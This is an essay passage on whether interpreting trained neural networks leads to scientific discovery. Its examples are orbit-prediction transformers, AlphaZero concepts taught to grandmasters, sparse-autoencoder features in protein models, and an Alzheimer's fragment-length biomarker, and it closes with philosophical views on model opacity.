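Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Kepler's rules are enough to predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides.

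Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. A network that already worked in terms of forces should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. The researchers repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, one of which was

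F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter under Newton's law but has no effect under this formula, which doesn't include distance. Two of the other four formulas also omit it. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law for every sample.

A search of this kind returns a formula for any data, so the five formulas are probably not laws the network uses. They mainly show that the network's force predictions don't follow any simple law. As with the Othello networks, the test also measures what a network learns easily with further training, which may differ from what its activations already contain. Still, the results give little reason to think that someone who didn't know the law of gravity could have found it in this network.

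*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The embeddings started out random, so the network had to learn from examples which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the finished embeddings accounted for about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Such errors in position make it hard for the network to calculate the distance between two bodies.

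Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits, with one planet and a fixed sun, and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs, which made the networks less sensitive to their own small errors. They report that networks given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, while networks given only the most recent positions represented forces instead.

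Newton's method needs only two positions if the time step is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet is in a circular orbit at distance 1 from the sun, in units that make its acceleration 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987). The acceleration points towards the sun, so the last term is (−0.04, 0), and the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

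A researcher who looked inside these two kinds of network would therefore find different physics in each, although both learned from the same sort of orbits. Both accounts would be true, since the orbits are ellipses and the forces follow Newton's law. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law when they restricted what the network could see. Someone studying a phenomenon that nobody understands would have to guess which restriction leads to the deeper account.

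### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a network with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in the network's activations. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it might also have concepts that people lack.

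Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for them. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. From AlphaZero's search they took the line of play it preferred and a worse one, and used an optimisation method to find a direction with few non-zero entries such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

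where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. The direction then stands for something that the better line has more of. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

This produces many directions, including ones that represent familiar ideas or apply to a single position. The researchers used two filters to remove them:

- **Can another player learn it?** They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this weaker version on some of those positions and tested it on others, comparing the results with training on random positions. The requirement for a suitable weaker version removed 97.6% of the concepts.
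- **Is it new?** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The second filter tests novelty indirectly. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents positions from the two sets of games, but grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to use.

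Four top grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, which were different for each player. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
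| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour matters because White may sacrifice the queen a few moves later, which leaves White better if the black pawn has moved and lost if it hasn't. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept behind this puzzle before the training and two of four afterwards.

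The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because each change is a whole number of puzzles, and whole-number changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

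A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group. The researchers could, for example, have had some players study AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions and then solve the same puzzles. They made a comparison like this when they trained the weaker versions of AlphaZero, but not with the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, though they think players this strong already do so. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

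The scores could also understate what the players learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note that grandmasters in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but decided against it, which counted as a wrong answer.

Ideas are easier to test in chess than in most subjects because the rules decide who wins. AlphaZero's victories are good evidence that its ideas usually work, and that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of its activations. It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. The researchers describe the bishop concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The players may have acquired a skill that nobody can yet put into words, which would make it hard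 for others to criticise or build on.

### Missing labels in a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids, much as other language models learn to predict words. *From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review, describes earlier evidence that these models pick up information about shape. In one analysis, up to 63% of the strongest attention connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review warns that this doesn't prove the models rely on shape to make their predictions.

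In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the 8-million-weight version of ESM-2, a protein model. They compared the resulting features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts maintain. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched at least one label well, compared with at most 46 of the model's own units. When they repeated the procedure on a control model with shuffled weights, hundreds of features matched single amino acids, but none matched the more complex biological labels. The matches to complex labels therefore depend on what the model learned, unlike many of the readable features found in random language models.

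Some apparent mistakes turned out to be labels missing from the Swiss-Prot database. One feature is active on a single amino acid in a short pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, which lists a Nudix pattern in that protein. They confirmed a missing label for another region, peptidase S1, in the same way.

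These labels were missing from Swiss-Prot, but InterPro already had them, so they weren't new to science. The finding resembles Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge, except that a network drew attention to the gap. InterPro assigns most of its labels by comparing sequences, so a match there is weaker evidence than a laboratory experiment.

A third feature led to a suggestion that may be new. It is active next to the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Most of the proteins that activated it had no labels for these binding sites, so Simon and Zou used one labelled protein to suggest where the sites are in the unlabelled ones. They say these suggestions still need validation.

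Other groups have used the same approach to generate hypotheses. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to protein models in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) covers how well small antibodies withstand heat. Some of the model's features correspond to known causes of stability, and others point to amino acids whose role nobody had described. Those amino acids are candidates for experiments. Experts still had to work out by hand what most of the features meant.

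### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious claim comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, a company that builds models for biology. In 2026 they announced that they had found a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's by studying a network. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

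The network, Prima Mente's Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and learned from DNA sequences and methylation, a chemical change to DNA that affects which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from these fragments, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the network's activations. To find out which of these the classifier relied on, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had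 expected methylation to matter most. Scientists already used fragment length in cancer detection research, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

The researchers then tested the idea without the network. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 measurements, and kept the 11 that most consistently separated patients from healthy people among the original 81 people. They used these 11 in a simple statistical model to classify 25 people from a different study. For comparison, they also built models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

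Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measurements | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This is the right kind of test, because it uses new people and simple measurements that anyone with the samples could repeat. The result for fragment length is probably better than chance. But with only 25 people, the intervals are wide and overlap a good deal, so it is much less certain that fragment length works better than the older measurements. The combined model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't just detect brain disease in general.

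Goodfire says that fragment length may reflect the disease or may only correlate with something else, such as a difference in how the samples were collected. Success in a second group of people makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of the first group, but doesn't establish a biological cause. The companies ran this test themselves, and Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. Until those results are in, "a promising candidate" is a better description than "a major finding".

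### Does it matter how the model works?

Philosophers disagree about whether scientists have to understand a model before they can learn from it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to model, rather than the model's opacity.

One of Sullivan's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people who only mildly prefer neighbours like themselves end up in separate neighbourhoods. Someone can learn from this model without knowing how a programmer coded it. Sullivan also compares two kinds of image classifier. Doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that detects cancer from photographs of moles has a well-supported link to its subject. A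 network meant to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces lacks that support, because it may be picking up on grooming or camera angle.

The Alzheimer's case supports her view. The researchers know fairly well what the classifier relies on, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether fragment length has anything to do with the disease. More work on the network's insides wouldn't settle that.

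The orbit case is harder for Sullivan. Vafa and colleagues simulated the orbits with Newton's law, so the data reflect it, and the network's predictions are excellent. Yet the predictions don't help anyone understand why planets move as they do. Sullivan could reply that the evidence links the network only to the planets' positions, not to the forces. She also accepts that people need some general idea of how a model works, and objects only to demanding full transparency.

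Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart raise a similar objection in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*. They accept Sullivan's claim for a weak sense of understanding. But if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, they argue, ignorance of how the network works hinders that understanding. A doctor who trusts an accurate skin-cancer classifier can identify more cancers without learning more about what makes a mole dangerous.

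In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede relies on an old distinction between how scientists come up with an idea and how they justify it. He argues that a network's opacity matters if its output is the justification, but much less if the network only suggests an idea that scientists then justify in some other way.

One of his examples is a 2021 collaboration in which mathematicians and DeepMind trained a network to predict a number called a knot's signature from measurements of the knot's geometry. They checked which measurements affected the predictions most and narrowed the search to three. The mathematicians then guessed a relationship between these three and the signature. Their first guess was false, but they later proved a related theorem. The proof doesn't mention the network, so people can accept the theorem without understanding the network.

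Duede's distinction explains why independent evidence is so important and leaves a role for interpretability. Without some way of finding out what affected the predictions, the mathematicians would have had an accurate network but much less idea of what to prove, and Goodfire's researchers would probably have started with methylation. If fragment length turns out to predict Alzheimer's in thousands of new patients, it will be a biomarker even if the researchers misinterpreted the nine features.
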